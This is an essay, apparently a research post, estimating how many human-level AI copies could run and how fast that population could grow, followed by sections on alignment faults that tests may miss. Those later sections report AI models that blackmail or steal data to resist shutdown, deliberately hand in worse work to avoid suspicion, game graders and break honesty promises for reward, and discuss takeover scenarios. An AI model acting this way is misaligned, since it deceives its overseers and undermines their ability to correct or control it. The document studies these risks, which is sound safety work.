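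In the Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky estimates that there could be several hundred million copies of the first human-level AI. He assumes in a footnote that this AI takes 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run. The compute used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. The owner could instead use it to run 300 million copies for a year each.

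The result is a total amount of work. The number of copies that could run at once depends on how long training took. If it took a year, the same chips could run 300 million copies at a time. If it took only 100 days, the chips must be more powerful and could run over a billion. None of these figures accounts for AIs working nights and weekends, which would make them equivalent to about four times as many full-time employees.

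Karnofsky took his inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra that forecasts AI partly by comparison with the brain. He assumed that running each AI takes about a tenth of the compute in the report's central estimate, which would shrink the 300 million to 30 million. He also assumed about ten times as much training compute as the report expected anyone to have by 2036, the year in his example. He explains that he used the report's assumptions for an early arrival of human-level AI, and that using all of its central assumptions would give an even larger population.

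The more compute human-level AI takes to train, the more chips its developer must own by the time it succeeds, and the more copies those chips can run. In the most extreme case, from a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson imagined an AI that takes 10³⁶ FLOP to train, a million times Karnofsky's figure, and 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to run. If its developers then spent another 10³⁶ FLOP on AIs doing software research, they could run about 3 trillion of them for a year. If human-level AI comes soon, from training runs not much larger than today's, the first population should be far smaller than this, and probably smaller than Karnofsky's.

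### Counting OpenAI's digital workers

By 2025, a count could start from the tokens that a company's models actually produced. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) did this for GPT-5 in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* They estimated OpenAI's daily token output in two ways.

The first starts from hardware. Epoch AI, where the three work, estimated that OpenAI had chips equivalent to 1.1 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, and used about 44% of them to run models. Allowing for idle time, those roughly 480,000 chips could do around 10²⁵ FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so OpenAI could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

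The second method estimates tokens from usage. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. If the average message took 4,000 tokens, and software that calls OpenAI's models directly added another quarter, the total was 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion. As a rough check, Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or over 30 trillion a day.

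The number of tokens a person processes in a day is harder to estimate. People write few words in a working day compared with what they read and think, so Epoch AI used an estimate of thinking speed, 380 words a minute. That is about 182,000 words, or 240,000 tokens, over eight hours. On this basis, 19 trillion tokens a day is equivalent to the work of about 80 million people.

But GPT-5 may need more tokens than a person to do the same work. METR gave models software tasks and timed people on the same ones. On a task that takes a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens, whereas a person thinking at 380 words a minute uses about 30,000. Matching eight hours of a person's work would then take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day would equal 2.4 to 24 million workers.

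Neither conversion is right for every job. GPT-5 can translate a document with far fewer tokens than a translator's hours of thinking would suggest, so the software tasks may make it look less efficient than it often is. Epoch AI therefore combined the two approaches and reached a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. (The post's abstract speaks of "tens of millions".)

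The interval is wide because both inputs are uncertain. With 10 trillion tokens a day and 8 million tokens per worker, OpenAI could match just over a million people. With 100 trillion tokens a day and 240,000 per worker, it could match over 400 million. The estimate of tokens per worker contributes more to that spread than the estimate of total tokens.

Epoch AI's figure of 7 million AIs is over three times the workforce of the world's largest employer, which has 2.1 million staff. It is also hundreds of times the 10,000 or so people who work at the leading AI companies, which matters if the AIs do AI research. Even if the figure were several times higher, the world's working population would still be about a hundred times larger.

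The estimate of 7 million describes how much work OpenAI's hardware could have done if OpenAI had used all of it for tasks that GPT-5 could already do. In practice, much of that computing power was answering people's questions in ChatGPT. OpenAI also could not have replaced 7 million people, because most jobs include some tasks that GPT-5 could not do.

### Counting agents from memory chips

A year later Epoch AI estimated how many agents could run on the whole industry's AI hardware, including hardware not yet made. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) summarises the calculation, which has three steps.

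The count begins with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged alongside the processor in an AI chip. This memory is so scarce that it limits how many AI chips anyone can make. Epoch AI projected how much of it manufacturers would ship from 2025 to the end of 2027.

Epoch AI then converted the memory into a number of chips. AI chips vary greatly in power, so it expressed the total as the number of GB300s (a recent Nvidia chip) that the memory could supply.

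Finally, Epoch AI multiplied the number of chips by the number of agents that one chip can run at once, counting as an agent one continuously running session of a model like those behind the coding tools Claude Code and Codex. It estimated agents per chip from serving benchmarks, which measure how many users or agents a set of chips can handle, and from the cost of an hour of an agent's work. Costs are presumably most useful for models such as Claude, which outsiders cannot test on their own chips because they don't have the weights. If renting a chip costs $6 an hour, say, and running an agent costs $2 an hour, the chip must be running about three agents.

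AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, replays real sessions of coding agents and measures how many a system can serve at once while meeting a required speed. According to the news site Forkast, the required speed ranges from 20 to 180 tokens a second for each agent, and at the faster level the system also has to begin each reply within 3 seconds instead of 10. At 20 tokens a second, a rack of 72 GB300 chips could serve 91,507 agents per megawatt of power. A stricter speed requirement would give a lower figure for the same rack, so the number of agents a chip can run depends on how fast each agent has to be.

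Epoch AI estimated 33 to 171 million agents at once, using the most capable models. If they ran day and night, they would work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has around 100 million knowledge workers, so even the low end exceeds their total hours.

The numbers are much larger with a more efficient model. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, could run as about 1.9 billion agents on the same hardware. Running nonstop, they would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees.

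These figures assume that all of the hardware runs agents, so in that respect they are upper limits. In practice companies will use some of it for training, research and other services. When Li and Bye estimate the revenue that the hardware could bring in, they conservatively assume that only 20% of the compute serves paying customers, which would support about 7 to 34 million of the most capable agents. Chips also can't run agents until they are in a working data centre, so construction delays could push some of the population past 2027. On the other hand, the total leaves out chips that shipped before 2025.

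### Why the estimates differ

The main estimates do not count the same thing on the same chips:

| Estimate | Chips included | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | Those that trained GPT-4 | Instances writing 10 tokens a second | 300,000 |
| Karnofsky in Cold Takes, 2022 | Those that train the first human-level AI | Copies running for a year | About 300 million |
| Denain and colleagues, 2025 | Those OpenAI used to run models | Workers' output, on tasks AI can do | 7 million |
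| Li and Bye, 2026, best models | Those that memory shipped in 2025–2027 could supply | Sessions running at once | 33–171 million |
| Li and Bye, 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro | The same | Sessions running at once | 1.9 billion |

Some of the gaps shrink or change when the estimates use the same unit. Davidson's worker writes 10 tokens a second around the clock, or 864,000 tokens a day. At that rate, OpenAI's 19 trillion daily tokens in 2025 equal the output of 22 million workers, compared with Davidson's 300,000 for GPT-4. OpenAI's chips could produce about 70 times as many tokens, but part of that increase arises because Davidson counted only the chips from one training run, whereas Epoch AI counted every chip that OpenAI used to serve its models.

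The choice of which chips to count matters even more in comparing Epoch AI's two estimates. In 2025 OpenAI's 480,000 chips could support 7 million digital workers, or about 15 per chip. The world then had AI chips equivalent to about 10 million H100s, according to AI 2027. If all of them had run GPT-5 as efficiently as OpenAI's did, they could have supported around 150 million digital workers. Counting everyone's chips instead of only OpenAI's is therefore enough to raise the estimate from 7 million to more than 100 million, without any new technology or factories.

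This figure for 2025 is already near the top of the range for the much larger stock of hardware in 2027, partly because the two are in different units. One counts sessions running at the same time and the other counts days of human output, and one fast agent can do the work of several people on a task that suits it. The best models of 2026 may also need more compute per agent than GPT-5 did. Adjusting for working hours raises the 2027 range to 140–700 million, but that range still measures time worked rather than output.

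Epoch AI's token-based estimate is larger than its brain-based one partly because the two assume different working hours. Epoch AI calculates that if each worker needed 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, as a brain might, OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP a day would support only about 100,000 workers. The post describes this as around 500 times smaller than its token-based estimate, but the median of that estimate, 7 million, is only about 70 times larger. The brain calculation also assumes 24 hours of work a day, while the token calculation assumes eight. Using eight hours for both raises the brain-based figure to about 350,000, a twentieth of the median.

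The remaining gap is about how much computation skilled work requires. Current models do some tasks with far less computation than the brain figure, which is evidence that those tasks don't require that much. It is weaker evidence about the tasks they still fail. A model that could handle every remote job might need many more weights, or might have to think for much longer before each decision. If it needed ten times as many tokens as GPT-5 for a day's work, the same chips would support a tenth as many workers.

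This uncertainty affects the October 2026 estimates too. No publicly available model can yet do all the work of an ordinary remote employee, so the 33 to 171 million agents are not fully human-level. The 1.9 billion running on a cheaper model are further from that level. If the first human-level model costs as much to run as the best models of 2026, the chips shipped through 2027 could run tens of millions of copies or more almost immediately. If a model as cheap as DeepSeek V4 Pro reached human level, those chips could supply more working hours than the world's roughly 5 billion people of working age.

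## What would make the population grow and what would limit it

The number of human-level AIs would depend on how much hardware exists, how much of it each copy needs and whether anyone would pay for their work. In 2026 the amount of hardware is growing, running an AI of a given ability costs less every month, and customers want more AI services than companies can supply.

### More chips, and chips better suited to agents

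According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, it grew about sixfold. Some signs suggest that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The capacity to run agents has grown faster, because it also depends on memory. Li found that it rose 4.6-fold in a year (90% interval: 4.2- to 5.1-fold), comparing all the AI chips sold by mid-2026 with all those sold by a year earlier. Li scored each chip by how many agents' requests it could serve at once. iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report, describes the test case, in which each request comes with 262,000 tokens of context already in memory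 and adds about 1,000 new ones.

Agent capacity grew faster than calculating speed, which grew 2.6-fold, mostly because of a single new generation of chips. In Li's model, Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the agent capacity of the older H200. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips, which include the GB300, supplied 73% of the world's agent capacity but only half of its calculating speed.

Epoch AI expects growth to slow. The step from the GB300 to Nvidia's next platform should multiply a chip's agent capacity by about 2.2, whereas the previous step multiplied it by eight. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 also added only 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier. If a whole year's additions grew at that rate, total capacity would grow about 3.6-fold in the following year.

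The scores are predictions from a model of the hardware. When Epoch AI checked them with Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, a GB300 produced only about half the predicted output. Results also depend on the task. NVIDIA advertises that the GB300 can run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200, based on a benchmark whose requests average only about 27,000 tokens.

For a while, the companies with the best models can increase their computing power faster than the world's stock of chips grows, by renting chips that now do other work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Taking over all the rest would multiply their share by five to seven, and after that their compute could grow only as fast as the world's total.

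### Cheaper copies

The cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark has fallen about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated this from the cheapest way to reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did as well for about $0.0004 a question. Costs fell more slowly for games, at 7- to 10-fold a year, and faster for mathematics, at 16- to 19-fold.

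The price of a given AI ability falls fastest when the ability is new, by about 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls 4.7-fold a year. Human level is a fixed standard, so the price of human-level AI might fall in the same way. If the first human-level AI cost $100 an hour to run, a 75-fold drop over the next year would bring that to $1.33 an hour.

But the population might not grow by as much as the price fell. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. A price cut that only reduces a company's profit doesn't let its chips run more copies. In comments under the article, one reader points out that investors have been covering AI companies' losses. Another points out that finished work also involves retries, checks and a person to approve it, and expects the cost of these to fall much more slowly.

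### Reinvested earnings and AIs that improve efficiency

Karnofsky imagined AIs earning money and buying hardware to run more copies. At present, companies earn the money from their AIs and buy the hardware. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute was about to double from $3 billion to $6 billion. By October, Anthropic's annualised revenue was $65 billion, according to Stewart's October issue of *The Epoch Brief*.

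How fast this loop runs depends on how much each agent earns. Suppose the hardware for one agent costs $5,000, and the agent earns $10,000 a year after running costs. An owner who reinvested everything could buy hardware for two more agents for each existing one, tripling their number in a year. If each agent earned only $500 a year, their number would grow by 10% a year.

AIs can also increase their own numbers by reducing the compute that each agent needs. A 10% cut would let the same chips run 11% more agents, even if no agent became more capable. AI companies already use agents heavily in research. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month, though this doesn't measure how much the agents discover. In October, the best models could not yet automate AI research, according to a test built by Epoch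 AI.

### Why the rates overlap

Multiplying these rates together would be a mistake because the 4.6-fold growth in agent capacity already includes the growth in the number of chips, and the 13-fold fall in price already includes some of the improvement in the chips.

Suppose a company doubles its spending on chips, each dollar buys twice as much agent capacity as before, and better algorithms let an agent do the same work with a third of the compute. The company's capacity has grown fourfold, and it can do 12 times as much work. The cost of a piece of work has fallen sixfold, but multiplying that by the fourfold growth in capacity would count the better chips twice and wrongly give 24.

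Developers also spend much of their savings on more capable models. The number of state-of-the-art agents therefore grows more slowly than the number that could run at last year's level of capability.

### When AIs could outnumber people

The table shows how long a population of agents would take to pass 8.2 billion, roughly the number of people alive. It assumes a constant growth rate and that all the chips run agents, so it is not a forecast. The starting figure of 100 million lies within Li and Bye's range for the best models of 2026 running on chips shipped through 2027. The last column assumes that a human-level AI needs ten times as much compute as those models, so the same chips could run only 10 million.

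| Growth in agent capacity | Years from 100 million agents | Years from 10 million agents |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6-fold a year, as in the year to mid-2026 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| 3.3-fold a year, as in the latest quarterly additions | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| 2.5-fold a year, as for the computing power of chips sold | 4.8 | 7.3 |

If ten times the compute were needed, the crossing would come about a year and a half later at the fastest growth rate and two and a half years later at the slowest. A tenfold error in estimating today's population therefore matters less than it might seem, as long as growth continues. Better algorithms could also offset the tenfold increase, and would do so in under a year if the whole 13-fold annual fall in price came from using less compute.

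AIs could work more total hours than people well before they outnumbered people. Because agents can run around the clock, about 1.2 billion of them would work as many hours as all 5 billion people of working age would in full-time jobs. Growing from 100 million agents to 1.2 billion would take 1.6 years if the number grew 4.6-fold a year, or 2.7 years if it grew 2.5-fold.

### Hanson's economics of copied minds

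Whether owners would run that many agents depends on whether each extra one earns enough to cover its cost. Hanson analyzes this question for an economy of uploads, which he calls "ems" (short for emulations), in *The Age of Em* (2016).

Suppose an em bookkeeper earns $10 an hour and costs $2 an hour to run. Whoever makes another copy gains $8 an hour, so people keep making copies. The extra bookkeepers compete for customers, which pushes down their wage. Copying stays profitable until the wage falls to $2. If cheaper hardware then reduces the running cost to $1, copying starts again. Hanson concludes that, in a competitive market without strict limits on copying, wages fall close to the cost of keeping a mind running. Human wages usually stay well above subsistence because people can't multiply as fast as an economy can grow.

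The central step applies to AI models at least as well as to ems. Copying a model is just as easy, and the company doesn't have to give the model time off or persuade it to be copied. The market in 2026 already shows some of the pattern. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) guesses that OpenAI keeps about half of what it charges for its GPT models as gross profit, whereas Kimi K2.6, which anyone with the hardware can run, sells for close to its running cost.

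Other parts of Hanson's account fit AIs less well. Ems are copies of particular people, and they own their earnings and must be willing to work. An AI's earnings go to the company that runs it, so "pay" here means the price of the AI's work. Ems also stay at roughly human ability, whereas a company can replace a generation of models with a more capable one within months. And if only one company had a human-level model, it could run fewer copies to keep the price of their work high.

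Hanson's argument also doesn't determine how large the population would get. Copying might stop at 50 million bookkeepers or at 5 billion, depending on how much more bookkeeping people buy as it gets cheaper. In either case, people who do the same work would find it hard to charge much more than the AIs' running cost. When chips are scarce, that cost includes a high rent for the hardware, so much of the gain goes to whoever owns the chips.

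### Limits on supply

Chip factories can't expand quickly. A new one can take about three years to build, according to a Goldman Sachs estimate reported in Business Today's *AI agents are coming for every day tasks*. Dylan Patel, the founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects the tightest limit by 2030 to be ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the finest circuits. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, he also predicts an enormous shortage of memory.

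Agents need a lot of memory because they keep rereading their earlier work. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, more than 85% of agents' tokens are text that the model has processed before, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. The memory maker Micron expects shortages to worsen in 2027 and 2028, according to the same report. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the world's Blackwell chips could have produced about 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input per request, but only 500 million with 128,000. A human-level AI that had to keep months of a project in its working memory would be expensive to run, even if it did little computation.

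Electricity is a smaller obstacle, at least for efficient models. AI already draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At the AgentPerf test's rate of 91,507 slow agents per megawatt, 8.2 billion agents would need about 90 gigawatts plus cooling, or less than 3% of the world's electricity. If each agent needed ten times as much power, the total would be about a quarter of the world's electricity, and building enough power stations could take decades. For the next few years, Goldman Sachs lists electricity among the likely constraints, while Patel thinks the United States can supply enough.

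Money could become a limit sooner. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's output. In June, Epoch AI expected investment by five of the largest builders to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, growth at that rate would require total spending to more than double every year. Doubling annually from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $16 trillion in 2031, more than a tenth of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

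The population could keep growing even if spending stopped rising. If a population of 100 million agents has been growing 4.6-fold a year, 78 million of them run on hardware added in the past year. Suppose spending then stays level and each dollar buys 30% more capacity every year, about the historical rate of improvement for AI chips. The population would pass 8.2 billion after about 12 years, or 13 if owners scrapped chips after five years. It would get there sooner if the models became cheaper to run.

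### Demand, and the organisations that would use the work

Stewart calls it an open question whether there will be demand for as many agents as the chips could run. In 2026 demand exceeds supply. Epoch AI estimated in May that token use was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce tokens from a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. AI chip rental prices had risen by about 30% during the year. Epoch AI expects such a shortage to push everyday users towards smaller models, so the shortage might reduce the average agent's ability more than the number of agents.

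Token use is a poor measure of useful work, though, because so many tokens go to rereading. Longer-term forecasts are also more modest. Goldman Sachs expects token use to grow 24-fold between 2026 and 2030, or about 2.2-fold a year. If the number of agents grew at that rate, it would go from 100 million to 8.2 billion in five and a half years.

Existing work would not be enough to occupy 8.2 billion agents. Running nonstop, they would work as many hours as 34 billion full-time employees, about seven for every person of working age. Most of them would have to do things that nobody pays for now. A hospital might have an agent reread every patient's notes each night, or a city might have one check every building permit against all its earlier decisions. Such work could be worth buying at a few cents an hour, but very little of it would be at $20. The population could therefore stop growing well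 short of 8.2 billion if running costs stopped falling.

Even useful work has to fit into organisations that people run. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI will be transformative but argue that the pace will depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in AI's capabilities. An insurer that installs AI claims handlers still has to reorganise its records, decide who is liable for mistakes and satisfy its regulator. In an earlier paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between AI methods, the applications people build with them and the adoption of those applications. Each has its own timescale, and they expect the economic effects to take decades.

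The evidence so far gives this view partial support. In a McKinsey survey cited by Tom's Hardware, 40% of respondents from large organisations said they were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. That is much slower than the growth in chips. But Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in one quarter, so customers who adopt AI can increase their use very quickly. AI companies also don't need to wait for insurers and hospitals, since they can use agents for their own research, at least until extra researchers stop helping.

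AI agents could also outnumber people even if adoption is slow. *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that controlling AI will become a growing part of people's jobs. If every person of working age supervised two agents, there would be 10 billion agents, which is more than the number of people. This calculation doesn't show that people could supervise that many agents effectively.

### Delay or prevention

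Shortages of chips, memory, power and money mostly affect when AIs could outnumber people. They would prevent it only if a shortage lasted until human-level AI was obsolete, or if human-level AI needed vastly more hardware than today's best models. Demand is a more plausible permanent limit, because nobody has to run an agent whose work is worth less than its electricity. But more agents become worth running whenever running costs fall, and AIs could work more total hours than people with only about a seventh as many agents as there are people.

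A long delay would still change the argument. If AIs stay near human level for only a few years but take 12 years to outnumber people, they will by then be far more capable than the ones counted here.

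## Why gradual arrival may not remove alignment faults, and how copying spreads them

### How a slow takeoff helps

The argument from numbers depends on many AIs sharing alignment faults that nobody corrects in time. A slow takeoff is the best reason to doubt that premise, because developers would release many generations of weaker AI before human-level AI. A weak model that lies about its work does limited damage, and its developer can study the fault, change the training and check whether the next model still has it. Meanwhile, courts, insurers and regulators would learn how AI goes wrong and what to demand of the companies that make it.

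Karnofsky points out in Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* that car makers crash test cars, let drivers try them on quiet roads and recall a model if testing missed a fault. The worst outcome is usually a few accidents.

AI companies sometimes learn from accidents too. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, people paid more attention to the automatically graded tasks on which developers train their models. Many of these tasks turned out to be faulty or impossible, so a model could earn its reward only by cheating. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that in response, by August, researchers at Anthropic had trained a version of Claude on the worst such tasks they could find, to see how this affected its behavior.

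Developers have also found remedies that work well beyond the cases they train on. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, using realistic conversations about health, law and other subjects. These conversations made up a small part of the later training. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception, flattery and cheating, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training*. Training on health conversations alone improved its results on cheating tests unrelated to health. Hostile prompts had less effect on the model than on an ordinary one, and harmful retraining did less to undo the improvement.

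A team led by Chloe Li in the Anthropic Fellows Program used invented memos, reports and case studies to explain values to a model before showing it examples of good conduct. The team then tested models in situations where an agent learns that its operators are about to shut it down and could resist by blackmail or by stealing data. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that the rate of harmful behaviour fell from 54% to 7% in one open model and from 68% to 5% in another. An existing OpenAI method reduced the rates in the same two models to 14% and 48%. Li's team did not check whether the improvement lasts after heavy reinforcement learning, the kind of training most likely to undo it.

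These results are good evidence that developers can change a model's character and that a fault in one generation need not appear in the next. But developers can correct only the faults they notice, and what they learn from a weak model must also hold for a stronger one.

### Faults that tests can miss

Karnofsky names one difficulty after King Lear, who divides his kingdom between two daughters who flatter him and discovers their contempt once he has given up his power. An AI that wanted to avoid being retrained or shut down would have a reason to behave well during testing, when developers can do either. Years later, AIs might run so much of the economy that they could take power from people permanently, and the same aim would give them a reason to behave differently. Nobody can test for this directly, because a realistic test would mean giving AIs a real chance to take over.

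Volkswagen's cars are a simpler example of behaviour that changed after the test. The company programmed the engines to control their emissions only in the laboratory, and on the road they gave off up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Investigators could measure the exhaust on ordinary roads, but AI developers have to simulate an opportunity to seize power, and a capable model may recognise the simulation.

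This problem would remain even if an AI hid nothing during tests. Suppose a company trains a model against deception and then catches it lying less often. The model may have become more honest or better at lying. It may also have become better at judging when it would be caught, in which case it would be fairly trustworthy while people could check its work, but not once they no longer could.

The argument from numbers makes the King Lear problem harder. A single human-level AI has almost no chance of seizing power on its own, so its good conduct reveals little about what it would do as one of 100 million. A slow takeoff would provide years of experience with AIs that could not have seized power, and people might take this as evidence about AIs that could.

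When Karnofsky described the lab mice problem, AI was not capable enough to deceive its supervisors in the way he feared, and it was unclear whether researchers could teach it to. He compared studying alignment with such AI to studying human medicine with only mice to experiment on. He expected the problem to be temporary, but worried that by the time researchers had a suitable AI to study, companies would already be copying it as fast as they could.

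Researchers now have much better AI systems to study. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a case that Anthropic recorded while testing its Claude Mythos model. The model got a task's correct answers without permission, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". As the optimistic view of slow takeoff predicts, Anthropic noticed this in a model that was in no position to take over anything. The lab mice problem has therefore become less serious since Karnofsky described it, but the King Lear problem has not, because no AI has yet had a real opportunity to take power.

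*Truth and advantage*, a response to a draft of Karnofsky's essay, describes a failure that fits neither problem. Suppose developers want an AI never to find out the shape of the Earth. They can train it to believe something else, but as it becomes more capable it will invent trigonometry or study the stars and work out the truth. Until then it believed what it was taught, and was not waiting for its supervisors to look away. Similarly, an AI could sincerely cooperate with people until it worked out that disobeying them would better serve one of its own aims. Developers could see this coming if models began to reason this way while still weak. If the discovery came late, a long and honest record of good behaviour would have given no warning.

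The most direct solution would be to read an AI's aims from its internal workings instead of inferring them from its conduct. In Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Karnofsky guesses that researchers have about an even chance of learning to detect deception this way if transformative AI is less than ten years off, and a better chance if it takes several decades. A slower takeoff would clearly help here. But if developers use the method in training and penalise every model whose internal workings look unsafe, they may end up with models whose workings only look safe.

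### Training that rewards seeming safe

Karnofsky's problems are ways a fault could stay hidden. Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasts he used in his estimate of the AI population, explains why training might produce such a fault in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. She imagines a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex on many kinds of difficult work. People and automatic measures score the results.

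The people who score Alex make mistakes. Suppose they give an honest report of a failed project 6 out of 10, a report that disguises the failure 8, and a report whose disguise they detect 0. If they detect a tenth of the disguises, dishonest reports average 7.2 and training favours dishonesty. If they detect a third, the average is only 5.3 and training favours honesty. A model that could tell which reports they would check closely could score higher than one that was always honest or always dishonest, by disguising failures only in the other reports.

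Cotra calls this "playing the training game". A model can do it only if it understands how people train it and what they can detect, and a company that wants a capable researcher will tend to produce such a model. Magma then puts many copies of Alex to work on science, and people gradually lose track of what the copies are doing. At some point the copies could get more reward by taking control of the scoring than by pleasing the people who score them. Copies that cared about something other than reward would have a similar reason to take control, because they could then pursue it freely. If Magma caught and penalised an early attempt, Alex might learn to be more patient.

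Cotra makes three assumptions: Magma builds the most powerful model it can without pausing, this kind of training is enough to make such a model, and Magma takes only obvious precautions against a takeover. She does not believe the assumptions about haste and precautions, but makes them to work out what would happen if nobody tried harder. She also expects a slower takeoff than the one in the story, with models that specialise more and keep learning from their work after release, but she expects the main argument to survive these changes. She concedes that a slower takeoff would leave more time to develop safer training and experiment on weaker models.

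The obvious precautions would fix many faults. A company can't sell a model that insults customers or deletes their software, so it would train those behaviors away, and the public would see AI get better behaved every year. That improvement would come from fixing faults people could see, and in Cotra's story it continues right up to the takeover.

The weak point in the argument is its assumption that Alex would come to care about its score. A model could earn high scores through habits that happened to work in training, without considering who was scoring it or how. When Cotra wrote, there was little evidence either way. Researchers can now measure how much a model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about its grader, the process that scores it.

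### Measuring whether models try to please their graders

A model trying to please its grader and a model trying to do what its developers intended behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI told the two apart by changing what models believed. They had an AI write thousands of documents, such as memos, news reports and training manuals, describing a world in which the grader rewards one thing and some other party wants the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on versions with the two preferences swapped. If each copy did what the grader rewarded in its own documents, the model was following the grader.

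To check the method, they trained one version of an open model to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please.

The researchers then applied it to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are copies saved at different stages of training. They began with trivial choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, so that the model would have no reason of its own to prefer either option. Averaged over 14 programming tests, later checkpoints were more likely to follow the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The results changed much less between checkpoints when the documents set two of the other parties against each other, so a general tendency to follow the documents more closely does not fully explain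 the shift toward the grader.

Another test required the model to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

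The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep the promise, so its honesty seems to have depended largely on the reward it expected.

The checkpoints came from a run that taught o3 skills and had no safety training, so they are not the o3 that OpenAI released. The promise test also compares only two stages of a single run. Both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking at the early stage, perhaps just because they mentioned honesty so often. Even so, the difference between the two sets grew almost fivefold, and companies are rapidly increasing their use of reinforcement learning. The result supports the step in Cotra's argument that most needed evidence, but it doesn't show that a model would seize power for the sake of reward.

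Anthropic's experiment with badly designed tasks had more mixed results. The model it produced, which Qi and colleagues called "Hacker Opus", cheated inventively on anything that resembled a graded exercise. In ordinary conversation it was as safe as the normal model. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, or to escape onto the internet when someone urged it to. But it would do such things if a prompt said that its work would be graded and the grader was clearly visible.

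In an earlier experiment, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure software and found that it became immoral in general, recommending theft and naming Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Hacker Opus suggests that bad training can also do narrower damage, which is harder to find. Anthropic knew to try adding a grader because it knew what it had trained the model on. A company that had trained a model the same way by accident might have tested it in ordinary conversation and passed it as safe.

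### How training selects traits that nobody asked for

Reinforcement learning can spread a trait without anyone intending to reward it, if the trait tends to turn up in successful attempts. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this "trait hitchhiking". They describe it with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes a population. In its simplest form,

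change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄

where z is the amount of the trait in each attempt, w is how strongly training reinforces that attempt, and w̄ is the average of w. Cov stands for covariance, which is positive if attempts with more of the trait get more reinforcement.

Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 20% of its attempts. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time and the others 50%, and training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its success. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.016, and the average success rate is 0.52. The share of attempts in which the model thinks about its grader therefore rises by 0.016 ÷ 0.52, or about 3 percentage points, in one round. After ten rounds it would be 61%, and after twenty, 91%. Real training is less regular, but Soubki and colleagues found that the equation's estimates closely tracked the results when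 they trained language models with a common form of reinforcement learning.

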